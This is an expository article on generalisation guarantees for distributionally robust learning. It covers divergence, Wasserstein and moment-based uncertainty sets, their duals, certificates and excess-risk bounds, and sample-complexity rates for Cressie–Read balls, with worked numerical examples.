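# Generalisation bounds for worst-case learning over uncertainty sets built from data

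## Learning against a worst case: the setting and the kinds of guarantee

Distributionally robust learning fits a predictor when the training data may not represent the cases the predictor will meet. An ordinary learner picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on the training sample. A distributionally robust learner builds a set of probability distributions around the sample and picks the predictor with the smallest worst-case average loss over that set. The idea comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Researchers began building the sets around data samples in the 2010s, which raised the question of what the method guarantees on data the learner has not seen. Theorems that answer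 this question are called generalisation bounds.

### Risk, samples and overfitting

Let P be the probability distribution that generates examples. An example z might be a patient's record together with the correct diagnosis. The learner does not know P and has only n independent draws from it, Z_1, …, Z_n, which make up the training sample. The learner chooses a predictor h from a hypothesis class H, the collection of predictors under consideration, and a loss ℓ(h, z) measures how badly h does on z. In classification the usual loss is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its expected loss:

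R(P, h) = E_P[ℓ(h, Z)].

Since P is unknown, the learner uses the empirical distribution P_n in its place, which puts weight 1/n on each training example. The risk under P_n is the average loss on the sample, R(P_n, h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h, Z_i). Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the h that minimises this average.

ERM picks the predictor with the best sample average, which is partly a matter of luck. Suppose 1,000 predictors each guess yes-or-no labels by independent coin flips, so each has a true error rate of 50%. On a sample of 20 examples, each predictor has about a 0.13% chance of making at most three mistakes. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 72%, and ERM will then select a predictor with an apparent error rate of 15% or less. Statisticians call this overfitting. Kuhn and colleagues note that it is called "error maximization" in finance and the "optimizer's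 curse" in decision analysis.

The law of large numbers does not help directly, because it applies to a predictor fixed before the sample arrives, and ERM chooses its predictor afterwards. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the difficulty to this dependence on the sample, which the usual proof handles by controlling the error of every candidate at once. This property, called uniform convergence, means that the largest value of |R(P, h) − R(P_n, h)| over all h in H is small with high probability. The amount of data needed depends on how rich H is, and the bounds in this subject use three complexity measures. The covering number of H at scale u is the smallest number of predictors such that every member of H has losses within u of one of them. Rademacher complexity measures how well losses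 in H can match random plus and minus signs attached to the sample points. The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is three for straight-line boundaries in the plane.

### The minimax problem and three ways to draw the set

Write U_ρ(P_n) for an uncertainty set of size ρ centred at the empirical distribution. Many authors say "ambiguity set" for the same thing. The learner solves

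minimise over h in H: sup { R(Q, h) : Q in U_ρ(P_n) }.

The supremum is the empirical robust risk of h, written R_ρ(P_n, h). Centring the same kind of set at the true distribution gives the robust risk, R_ρ(P, h), which the learner would like to know but cannot compute. As Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) point out in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, ERM is the special case where the set contains only P_n. For the sets below, duality turns the supremum over infinitely many distributions into a calculation on the sample.

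A divergence ball contains reweightings of its centre. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and let dQ/dP be the likelihood ratio, the factor by which Q makes an example more or less probable than P does. The f-divergence of Q from P, and the ball of radius ρ, are

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)], U_ρ(P) = {Q ≪ P : D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ}.

The condition Q ≪ P means that Q gives zero probability to every event that has zero probability under P. Most of the theory concerns the Cressie–Read family, f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)). Setting k = 2 gives the chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, and the limit k → 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with f(t) = t log t − t + 1. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) explains that a larger k penalises extreme likelihood ratios more heavily, so the worst case at a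 given radius is milder. The conjugate exponent k* = k/(k − 1) will matter for learning rates. The constants in these definitions vary between papers. For example, *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses (t − 1)² without the half, so a radius in that convention is twice the radius here.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 training records, 900 from the city and 100 from the countryside, and a classifier errs on 5% of the city records and 30% of the rural ones. Its error on the sample is 7.5%. If the rural share doubles to 20%, each rural record counts twice as much, each city record counts 8/9 as much, and the error rises to 10%. The chi-squared divergence of the new mix from the old one is 0.056, so a ball of radius 0.056 includes this shift. The ball also includes worse shifts. The worst one puts extra weight on the misclassified records from both city and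 countryside, and raises the error to about 16.3%.

A Wasserstein ball contains whatever one can reach from the centre by moving probability a short way. Let d(z, z′) be a distance between examples. For p ≥ 1,

W_p(P, Q) = inf (E[d(Z, Z′)^p])^(1/p), U_ρ(P) = {Q : W_p(P, Q) ≤ ρ},

where the infimum runs over all joint distributions of (Z, Z′) in which Z follows P and Z′ follows Q. Each joint distribution is a plan for carrying one pile of earth into the shape of another, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. Suppose a new clinic's blood-pressure cuff reads three units high. Every record moves by three units and the Wasserstein distance between old and new readings is 3. If no new reading happens to coincide with an old one, the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, and no divergence ball of either kind, however large, contains the new data. Gao and Kleywegt, in *Distributionally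 Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), give this restriction to the support of the centre as a reason to prefer Wasserstein balls.

The last family does without a distance between distributions and fixes a list of estimated averages. Choose a feature map Φ that turns each example into m numbers, estimate the average of each number, and admit every distribution that roughly reproduces the estimates:

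U = {Q : |E_Q[Φ(Z)] − τ| ≤ λ}, component by component.

Here τ contains the estimated averages, usually sample means, and λ contains a margin of error for each, which replaces the radius. Mazuelas and colleagues build their minimax risk classifiers on sets of this form. Scarf's newsvendor problem is a special case in which the mean and variance are known and the margins are zero. Unlike the balls, such a set would not close in on P even if the learner knew the averages perfectly, because different distributions can share the same averages. For example, a coin paying +1 or −1 with equal chance has mean 0 and variance 1, as does the standard normal distribution, so a set defined by those two averages contains both. Kuhn and colleagues observe that the worst-case value therefore generally fails to converge to the ordinary optimum, however much data the learner has.

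### A radius for sampling error and a radius for change

An uncertainty set built around P_n can serve either of two purposes, and the formula looks the same for both. Mixing up the two purposes is the most common confusion in the subject.

The set may be a confidence region for P. The sample is finite, P_n therefore misses P by a little, and the learner makes the set just large enough to catch P with high probability. More data bring P_n closer to P, so the radius should shrink as n grows. When there are only m possible outcomes, a classical limit theorem gives the radius explicitly. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) uses it in the form

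ρ = (f″(1)/2n) · χ²_{m−1, 1−α},

in which the last factor is the (1 − α) quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The coverage probability is 1 − α in the limit of large n. Every Cressie–Read divergence has f″(1) = 1, so for six outcomes and 95% confidence the radius is 11.07/(2n).

The set may instead model future change. The learner expects to use the predictor under some distribution Q other than P, and the radius is the assumed limit on how far Q is from P. More draws from P do not bring Q closer, so the radius stays fixed. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes this reading: if the target distribution lies within KL divergence ρ of P, then the risk under the target is at most the largest risk in the KL ball of radius ρ around P.

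With 100 observations of six outcomes, the confidence radius is 0.055, almost exactly the chi-squared divergence that doubled the hospital's share of rural patients. A reader who sees only "ρ = 0.055" cannot tell whether the author meant to allow for sampling error or for a change in the patient population. With 10,000 observations the confidence radius falls to 0.00055, and a ball of that size allows the rural share to rise only from 10% to about 11%. That is a sensible allowance for sampling error at that sample size, but it gives almost no protection against a real change in who comes to the hospital, which is as likely after 10,000 records as after 100.

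A learner who wants protection against distribution shift but lets the radius shrink with n therefore ends up, given enough data, doing ERM. Fixing the radius when only sampling error matters is less dangerous, but the minimised objective does not approach the ordinary risk, and the chosen predictor can stay more cautious than sampling error justifies at any sample size. Duchi and Namkoong likewise describe a radius of ρ/n for someone who cares about the risk under P itself and a constant ρ for someone who wants robustness to a shifted distribution, with the two estimators otherwise identical.

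In practice, a learner may need to allow for both distribution shift and sampling error. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) simulates a population shift of chi-squared size 0.080, where the quantity of interest is a tail average of a policy's effects. Even without sampling error, a bound that ignored the shift came out at −0.091, while the true value after the shift was −0.206. With samples of 40, 150 or 600 and a radius of zero, the bound essentially never covered the true value. Setting the radius near the expected shift and adding a margin that depends on the sample size fixed this.

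The radii of Wasserstein balls can be added because W_p obeys the triangle inequality. If Q is within ρ of P, and P is within r of P_n, then Q is within ρ + r of P_n. KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so its radii don't add in this way. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes a construction by Bennouna and Van Parys that uses two measures in succession, total variation distance for the step from the distribution of interest to a corrupted one, then KL divergence for the statistical error. It also warns that if the loss is unbounded, allowing any total-variation shift, however small, makes the worst case infinite, because a little probability can then move to where the loss is arbitrarily large.

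### The four guarantees

Let ĥ be the predictor that minimises the empirical robust risk over H. Theorems in this subject give one of four guarantees, each holding with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, where δ is a small number chosen in advance, such as 0.05.

A certificate bounds the ordinary risk by a number the learner can compute:

R(P, h) ≤ R_ρ(P_n, h) for every h in H.

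Some theorems add a small remainder on the right-hand side, or hold only for ĥ. The name goes back at least to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), where Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used it for the worst-case value over a Wasserstein ball of suitable size.

A bound on the robust generalisation gap compares two worst cases, one around P and one around P_n:

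|R_ρ(P, h) − R_ρ(P_n, h)| ≤ ε for every h in H.

Both sides of this guarantee involve a worst case, whereas only one side of the certificate does. The robust risk itself has to be estimated from the sample.

A bound on robust excess risk says that the learned predictor is nearly the best in its class by the robust standard:

R_ρ(P, ĥ) − inf { R_ρ(P, h) : h in H } ≤ ε.

And a bound on target excess risk names one distribution Q, the one met in use, and compares ĥ with the best predictor for that distribution:

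R(Q, ĥ) − inf { R(Q, h) : h in H } ≤ ε.

With Q = P this is the ordinary excess risk of statistical learning theory.

An example from Lee and Raginsky (2017), *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, shows how much the four can differ. Data are numbers between 0 and 2, and P is uniform on [0, 1]. There are two predictors, a safe one with loss 1 everywhere and a fragile one with loss 0 below 1 and some large loss, say 100, from 1 upwards. ERM always picks the fragile predictor, since no training example reaches the region where its loss is large. Suppose the Wasserstein ball has p = 1 and radius 0.005, and the largest of the learner's ten examples is 0.9.

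That largest example carries probability 0.1 and sits 0.1 away from the bad region. Moving half of its probability there uses up the radius, since 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and gives the fragile predictor an empirical robust risk of 0.05 × 100 = 5. The safe predictor scores 1, so the robust learner picks it. Around the true distribution, the same radius gives the fragile predictor a higher robust risk, because P has probability arbitrarily close to 1. The worst case moves all the probability between 0.9 and 1 into the bad region, which gives a robust risk of 10. The robust generalisation gap is therefore 5 for the fragile predictor and 0 for the safe one. The robust excess risk of the learned predictor is 0 on this sample. If all ten examples fall below 0.5, which happens about once in a thousand samples, the robust learner picks the fragile predictor and incurs a robust excess risk of 9.

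Now suppose that the distribution in use, Q, is P shifted right by 0.005, which lies inside the ball. Under Q the fragile predictor has risk 0.5 and the safe one still has risk 1. The learned predictor, though the best choice against the worst case, therefore has a target excess risk of 0.5. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that, in general, the minimax formulation does not by itself guarantee an improvement on ERM when the shift is not the worst one.

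### Coverage of P gives a certificate

The empirical robust risk R_ρ(P_n, h) is the largest risk of h over the set. If the set contains P, this gives the certificate R(P, h) ≤ R_ρ(P_n, h). If the set contains P with probability at least 1 − δ, the certificate holds with at least that probability.

This argument does not depend on H. Kuhn and colleagues state the result for all predictors at once, without a covering number or VC dimension. Mazuelas and colleagues describe the trade-off that makes this possible. ERM needs a class of predictors small enough for sample averages to be accurate across the class, whereas the robust approach needs a set of distributions large enough to contain P but small enough for the worst case to be informative. The argument also does not depend on how the learner chose the set. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) applies the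 same short proof to a radius output by a trained model, and requires only that the resulting ball contain P with the stated probability. For sets defined by averages, *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) restates the guarantee as an upper bound on classification error.

It is hard to ensure that the set contains P. A KL or chi-squared ball around P_n contains only reweightings of the training examples, so if P is continuous, the ball excludes it at every radius. Shrinking divergence balls still yield certificates, but by a different argument. Mazuelas and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods whose sets fix the distribution of the inputs to match the sample exactly. Wasserstein balls can contain a continuous P but may need to be large. In the two-predictor example, the empirical distribution of ten points is always at least 0.025 from the uniform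 distribution on [0, 1] in W_1, so the radius of 0.005 was at least five times too small for coverage. The certificate still held for both predictors on every possible sample, because the safe predictor's risk and bound were both 1, and the fragile predictor's risk was 0, which cannot exceed its bound. Coverage is sufficient for a certificate but far from necessary, and much of the later theory studies certificates that hold without it.

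A valid certificate is not necessarily useful. The set of all distributions is certain to contain P, but for 0–1 loss it usually certifies only that the error rate is at most 100%. Zeng and Lam add that even a tight certificate concerns only whether a reported number can be trusted. It does not compare ĥ with the best predictor in the class, as an excess-risk bound does.

### Robust excess risk is at most twice the largest gap

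The link between the gap and the excess risk is the standard argument for ERM with the robust risk in place of the ordinary one. Let Δ be the largest value of |R_ρ(P, h) − R_ρ(P_n, h)| over H. For any competitor h in H,

R_ρ(P, ĥ) ≤ R_ρ(P_n, ĥ) + Δ, by the definition of Δ,

R_ρ(P_n, ĥ) + Δ ≤ R_ρ(P_n, h) + Δ, because ĥ minimises the empirical robust risk,

R_ρ(P_n, h) + Δ ≤ R_ρ(P, h) + 2Δ, by the definition of Δ again.

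Taking the infimum over h gives a robust excess risk of at most 2Δ. Many proofs for sets of fixed radius start from this inequality, including those of the upper bounds in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026). When ρ = 0 in a divergence or Wasserstein ball, the inequality reduces to the classical bound for ERM.

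This inequality can be very loose. In the two-predictor example Δ was 5, so the inequality bounded the robust excess risk by 10, when its actual value was 0. The proof uses the gap only at ĥ and at the best competitor, but because ĥ depends on the sample, the gap is usually controlled for every predictor. Zeng and Lam avoid this when the set contains P. The worst-case risk of ĥ is then at least its risk under P, so they only need to control the gap at the best competitor.

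### Which guarantee goes with which purpose

A learner worried only about sampling error wants a certificate, meaning a guarantee that the ordinary risk will not exceed the value computed in training. To show that the predictor is also a good one, the learner needs a bound on its excess risk under P. Robust excess risk is not relevant here, because the radius only accounts for the finite sample and the predictor will be used under P, not under the worst distribution in the confidence region.

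When the set models change, a certificate for P answers a question the learner did not ask. What the learner needs is a bound on the robust generalisation gap, because for any Q in the set around P,

R(Q, h) ≤ R_ρ(P, h) ≤ R_ρ(P_n, h) + Δ.

The left inequality rests on the modelling assumption that Q lies within ρ of P, which training data from P alone cannot check. The right inequality is a statistical bound, and Δ falls as n grows. Showing that the learned predictor's worst-case risk is also close to the lowest in the class requires a bound on robust excess risk.

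Target excess risk suits a learner who will face one particular shifted distribution and wants to do well there, regardless of performance elsewhere in the set. Until recently, few theorems addressed it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes existing bounds as covering either performance without any shift or the worst case over the set, and instead measures excess loss under the shifted distribution. A small robust excess risk does not guarantee a small target excess risk. The safe predictor in the earlier example had zero robust excess risk, but twice its rival's loss on the distribution it actually faced.

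## How the worst case over distributions becomes an average over the sample

Standard tools for controlling sampling error do not apply directly to a worst case over distributions. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, bounds how far an average of bounded independent terms is likely to be from its mean. Most proofs therefore start by replacing the supremum with its dual, which is a minimum, over one or two real numbers, of an ordinary expectation under the centre of the set. If the centre is P_n, that expectation is an average over the training examples.

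### Lagrange multipliers for a divergence ball

Fix a predictor h and write ℓ for its loss ℓ(h, Z). Every Q in the divergence ball around P has a likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP, and E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[Lℓ]. The robust risk is therefore the value of the problem

maximise E_P[Lℓ] over L ≥ 0, subject to E_P[f(L)] ≤ ρ and E_P[L] = 1.

Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the first constraint and a multiplier η, of either sign, to the second. Adding both to the objective gives

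E_P[Lℓ] + λ(ρ − E_P[f(L)]) + η(1 − E_P[L]) = λρ + η + E_P[L(ℓ − η) − λf(L)].

If L satisfies the constraints, the left side is at least E_P[Lℓ]. So the largest value of the right side over all L ≥ 0, whether or not they satisfy the constraints, is an upper bound on the robust risk. That maximum is easy to find, because nothing ties the examples together any more and one can choose L separately at each of them. With the conjugate function f*(s) = sup {st − f(t) : t ≥ 0}, the best choice at an example with loss ℓ contributes λf*((ℓ − η)/λ). Every pair (λ, η) thus gives an upper bound, and the dual formula states that the best of these bounds is exact:

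R_ρ(P, h) = inf { λρ + η + E_P[λf*((ℓ − η)/λ)] : λ ≥ 0, η real }.

Equality follows from Slater's condition, which requires some L that satisfies the divergence constraint strictly. The constant L = 1 does so whenever ρ > 0, since f(1) = 0. *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026) follows these steps for a centre with finitely many outcomes. Duchi and Namkoong state the result for any P and credit it to Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues and to Alexander Shapiro.

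### One variable for the Cressie–Read family

For a Cressie–Read divergence with k > 1, one of the two variables drops out. Duchi and Namkoong insert the conjugate of f_k, shift η by λ/(k − 1) and solve for the best λ, which leaves

R_ρ(P, h) = inf over η of { c_k(ρ) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)_+^k*])^(1/k*) + η }, with c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

Here (x)_+ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so the factor after c_k(ρ) is the k*-norm of the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold η.

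There is a quick way to see why the conjugate exponent appears. Because E_P[L] = 1, the condition that Q lies in the ball simplifies to E_P[L^k] ≤ 1 + k(k − 1)ρ, which means that the k-norm of L is at most c_k(ρ). For any η,

E_Q[ℓ] = η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)_+] ≤ η + c_k(ρ) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)_+^k*])^(1/k*).

The last step applies Hölder's inequality, which bounds the mean of a product by the k-norm of one factor times the k*-norm of the other. A smaller k means a larger k*, so rare large losses count for more. Under KL divergence, the dual is the infimum over λ of λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], and Duchi and Namkoong point out that it is finite only when the loss has exponential moments.

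### Four training points

Suppose a predictor has losses 0, 0, 0 and 1 on four training points, the divergence is chi-squared with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, and ρ = 0.5. By symmetry the worst case gives some weight q to the bad point and (1 − q)/3 to each of the others. The likelihood ratios are 4q and 4(1 − q)/3, and the divergence works out to (4q − 1)²/6. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives

q = (1 + √3)/4 ≈ 0.683.

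The empirical robust risk is therefore 0.683, against an average loss of 0.25.

In the dual, c_2(0.5) = √2. For a threshold η below zero, the function to minimise is

√2 · √(((1 − η)² + 3η²)/4) + η.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 8η² − 4η − 1 = 0, whose negative root is η = (1 − √3)/4 ≈ −0.183. The first term is then 0.866 and the total is 0.683, the same as before. Other thresholds give valid but looser upper bounds, such as 0.707 at η = 0 and 0.871 at η = −1.

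The two-variable formula reaches the same value at λ = 0.433 and η = 0.25. This η is larger than the earlier one by λ. The multipliers also give the worst-case distribution, whose likelihood ratio at each point is 1 + (ℓ − η)/λ, or 2.73 for the bad point and 0.42 for the others. The worst-case value rises with the radius at rate λ, so increasing ρ from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.0043.

With 0–1 losses like these, the worst case depends only on the fraction of errors, and some classification proofs use this to avoid the dual.

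### Robustness as control of tail losses

In the one-variable formula, an example whose loss falls below the best threshold contributes nothing. Duchi and Namkoong conclude that guarding against every shift in a divergence ball amounts to controlling the upper tail of the losses under P. The radius determines how much of the distribution counts as the tail. In the four-point example, the threshold of −0.183 lies below every loss, so all four points contribute, though the bad one gets far more weight. Once the radius ρ reaches 1.5, the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the bad point.

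The limiting case is a risk measure from finance. Let k go to infinity while c_k(ρ) stays fixed at 1/α, which requires the radius to grow with k. The condition on the likelihood ratio becomes L ≤ 1/α, the conjugate exponent k* falls to 1, and the formula becomes

inf over η of { (1/α) · E_P[(ℓ − η)_+] + η }.

This is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Equivalently, it is the largest risk on any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of P. For the four points and α = 1/2, the worst half consists of one loss of 1 and one of 0, so the CVaR is 0.5, which the formula attains at η = 0.

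Duchi and Namkoong apply this to data drawn from several groups, where the learner doesn't know which observation belongs to which group. Each observation is its group's mean plus Gaussian noise, and the learner picks a single point to minimise squared error. With 90% of the data centred at 0 and 10% at 10, ordinary least squares gives an estimate near 1. As α shrinks to 0, the CVaR solution moves to 5, the point that minimises the largest distance to any group mean. Every divergence-robust risk is also a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different levels α, but Duchi and Namkoong say it is hard to match a radius to a subpopulation size. A practitioner who wants to protect any group above 10% of the data will find it easier to specify CVaR directly.

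### The dual for a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball lets examples move, and its dual charges for the movement:

R_ρ(P, h) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + E_P[φ_λ(Z)] }, where φ_λ(z) = sup over z′ of { ℓ(h, z′) − λd(z, z′)^p }.

The inflated loss φ_λ(z) is the highest value, over all points z′, of the loss at z′ minus λd^p(z, z′). It is never below the original loss at z, because the penalty is zero when z′ = z.

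An elementary proof comes from Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Let G(r) be the worst-case risk when the average transport cost is at most r, so that r = ρ^p gives the robust risk. G is concave, because mixing two transport plans averages both their costs and their risks. A concave function is the lower envelope of its tangent lines, which for r > 0 means

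G(r) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + sup over r′ of [G(r′) − λr′] }.

With the budget constraint gone, the inner supremum of E[ℓ(h, Z′) − λd(Z, Z′)^p] is taken over all joint distributions in which Z follows P and Z′ can follow any distribution. The expression can therefore be maximised separately for each value of Z, which gives the expectation of φ_λ. This step exchanges the supremum and the expectation, which requires a measurability condition. Zhang and colleagues show that the dual holds for every positive radius if and only if this condition holds.

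Earlier proofs used more advanced tools, and several relied on conic duality, which restricted them to uncertainty sets centred on a distribution supported on finitely many points in a convex space. The proof in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* instead explicitly constructs a distribution that is nearly the worst case. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) applies Sion's general minimax theorem to a model that covers several kinds of uncertainty set.

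The fragile predictor from the earlier example, whose loss jumps from 0 to 100 at 1, illustrates the formula with p = 1 and ρ = 0.005. At λ = 1000, moving the largest training point from 0.9 to 1 raises the loss by 100 but incurs a penalty of 100, and the penalty for moving any other point to 1 is larger. Every inflated loss is therefore 0, which leaves λρ = 5, the same empirical robust risk found earlier by moving probability directly. Around the true uniform distribution, the dual objective is 0.005λ + 5000/λ, which has a minimum of 10, also at λ = 1000.

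The dual can fail at ρ = 0. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else, with all the probability in the central distribution at the origin. Any positive radius allows all of that probability to move slightly away from the origin, so the robust risk is 1 for every ρ > 0 but 0 at ρ = 0.

### From the dual to a bound

Both duals have the form R_ρ(P, h) = inf over s of E_P[g_{h,s}(Z)], where s is the pair (λ, η) for a divergence ball and the single number λ for a Wasserstein ball. The functions g_{h,s} do not depend on the ball's centre P, so replacing P with P_n gives the empirical robust risk.

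Write A(s) = E_P[g_{h,s}] and B(s) = E_{P_n}[g_{h,s}], and suppose s_n minimises B. Then

inf A ≤ A(s_n) ≤ B(s_n) + sup |A − B| = inf B + sup |A − B|.

Exchanging A and B gives the reverse inequality, so the gap between the two minima is at most the largest gap between the two functions. Taking the supremum over h as well,

sup over h of |R_ρ(P, h) − R_ρ(P_n, h)| ≤ sup over h and s of |E_P[g_{h,s}] − E_{P_n}[g_{h,s}]|.

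The right side is an ordinary uniform convergence problem from learning theory, with no worst case over distributions. Its function class is slightly larger, because each predictor is paired with every value of one or two scalars.

Lee and Raginsky bound how much larger the class becomes in the Wasserstein case. If two losses differ by at most u everywhere, so do their inflated versions at the same λ. Changing λ by a changes an inflated loss by at most aD^p, where D is the largest distance between two examples. The covering number of the enlarged class at scale u is therefore at most the covering number of the original losses at scale u/2 times the number of grid points needed to cover the range of λ at scale u/(2D^p).

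The one-variable Cressie–Read formula needs an extra step because it contains a root of an average instead of an average. For each fixed η, Duchi and Namkoong apply a concentration inequality for convex functions of independent variables and separately bound the bias that the root introduces. They then extend the result to all values of η with a grid and a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities at the grid points. How fast the gap closes depends on k*.

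### Why the scalars need a bounded range

Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, names two obstacles to applying standard results to the two-variable dual: its domain is unbounded, and its objective can change arbitrarily fast. Since a finite grid cannot cover an infinite line and Hoeffding's inequality needs a bounded function, a proof must first show that the optimal dual variables lie in a known range for every predictor, whether the uncertainty set is centred at P or P_n.

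If the losses lie between 0 and M, the best λ is at most M/ρ. Taking t = 1 in the definition of the conjugate gives f*(s) ≥ s, so the dual objective is at least λρ + E_P[ℓ], which is at least λρ because the losses are nonnegative. The minimum of the dual objective is at most M, since no reweighting can push the risk above the largest loss, so λρ ≤ M at the minimum. Li proves a bound of this kind and shows that η can stay within the range of the loss.

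The second obstacle arises when λ is small. Divergence is then barely penalised, so likelihood ratios can become very large, and these ratios determine how steep the objective is. Li caps the likelihood ratio and keeps λ above a small positive cutoff. Restricting λ in this way raises the minimum by at most ρ times the cutoff. The error from the cap shrinks as the cap rises, provided f grows faster than linearly.

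The threshold η in the one-variable formula must be bounded. The objective equals η when η ≥ M, so it is at least M there, and it is also at least M at η = −M/(c_k(ρ) − 1). Because the objective is convex, Duchi and Namkoong can restrict η to the interval [−M/(c_k(ρ) − 1), M].

That interval becomes very long as ρ goes to 0, because c_k(ρ) goes to 1. For chi-squared, its lower end is −2.4M at ρ = 0.5 and about −200M at ρ = 0.005. At the smaller radius, (ℓ − η)_+ can be as large as 201M, and the error term in the concentration inequality is proportional to that maximum. Duchi and Namkoong's bound therefore contains the factor c_k(ρ)/(c_k(ρ) − 1), which rises from 3.4 to about 200 as ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.005.

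Yet the learning problem has not become 60 times harder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the robust risk in a chi-squared ball exceeds the ordinary risk by at most M√(ρ/2), which is 0.05M at the smaller radius. The robust generalisation gap is therefore at most 0.05M more than the gap for ERM. The bound grows so much because its proof allows for thresholds where the minimum is never attained. In the four-point example, the best threshold at ρ = 0.005 is about −4.1. It becomes more negative as the radius shrinks, roughly like 1/√ρ, but stays far from the limit of −200.

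How much a loose range for λ weakens the bound depends on how the range enters the proof. In Li's argument λ may run up to a multiple of 1/ρ, but the term λρ stays bounded, and so does the function being averaged. A longer range only adds grid points, and the union bound depends on the logarithm of their number, so 1/ρ appears only inside a logarithm. Lee and Raginsky's bound instead grows in proportion to the length of the range. For p > 1 that length increases as the radius ρ shrinks, and they acknowledge that their theorem does not reduce to the ordinary rate for ERM at ρ = 0.

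The lower end of the range can matter just as much. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) proves Wasserstein certificates containing constants that grow with 1/λ_low, where λ_low is a positive lower bound on the best multiplier. Such a lower bound exists only if the ball is too small for every example to be moved to the point of highest loss.

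## Divergence balls of fixed size: what robustness costs in data

In the one-variable dual, a learner has to estimate only one part of the robust risk, the k*-norm of the loss above a threshold. An ordinary average can be estimated from n examples with error of order 1/√n. When k* is above 2, the error in estimating the norm can shrink much more slowly, because a few rare examples may account for most of the norm. For bounded losses and Cressie–Read balls whose radius stays fixed as n grows, Duchi and Namkoong proved an upper bound on the error and a lower bound that no method can beat.

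### One predictor

Take a single predictor h, fixed before the sample arrives, with losses between 0 and M, where M is at least 1. Write c for the dual's factor c_k(ρ). If n is at least 3 and at least k, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R_ρ(P, h) − R_ρ(P_n, h)| ≤ 10M · n^(−1/max(k*, 2)) · c² · max(c/(c − 1), 2) · (1/k + √(log(2/δ) + 2 log n)).

The power of n reflects how far the estimated norm can move when the sample changes. Suppose every training loss is 0. When k* is above 2, raising one loss to a lifts the norm to a·n^(−1/k*), the most that any change of Euclidean size a can do. When k* is 2 or less, a change of that size has the most effect when spread evenly over all the examples, and it moves the norm by only a·n^(−1/2). A concentration inequality then turns this sensitivity into a bound on the random error.

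The other factors come from separate steps of the proof. One c multiplies the norm in the dual, and the second appears when the proof goes from one threshold to all of them. The maximum, times M, bounds how far a loss can exceed the threshold. The 2 log n comes from the grid of thresholds, and log(2/δ) comes from the confidence level.

The term 1/k covers a bias that is always downward. The root of a sample average is, on average, below the root of the true average, and minimising over the threshold lowers the result further. The empirical robust risk of a fixed predictor therefore underestimates its true robust risk on average.

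Constants and logarithms aside, the rate depends on k as follows.

| k | k* | n^(−1/max(k*, 2)) at n = 10,000 | n at which it reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.046 | 1 million |
| 1.25 | 5 | 0.16 | 10 billion |

The chi-squared divergence (k = 2) has the slowest-growing penalty in the family for which the error still shrinks at the ordinary rate of n^(-1/2) in the sample size n. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data at k = 2, 8 times as much at k = 1.5 and 32 times as much at k = 1.25.

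The theorem describes how the error scales, but its constants are too large to give a useful numerical guarantee at moderate sample sizes. With k = 2, ρ = 0.5, M = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 3.6 at n = 10,000, although the loss never exceeds 1. The bound falls below 1 only at around 155,000 examples. With k = 1.5, it is about 20 at n = 10,000.

### A whole class of predictors

A learner who picks ĥ after seeing the data needs the bound to hold for every h at once. If the losses of two predictors differ by at most u on every possible example, their robust risks also differ by at most u, wherever the ball is centred. We can therefore cover the class with N predictors in the sup norm (the largest difference over all examples), apply the theorem to each, and add up the failure probabilities. This changes the term log(2/δ) to log(2N/δ) and raises the leading constant from 10 to 30.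 The argument that bounds excess risk by twice the largest gap then gives ĥ a robust excess risk of order n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to logarithms, with a constant of 60.

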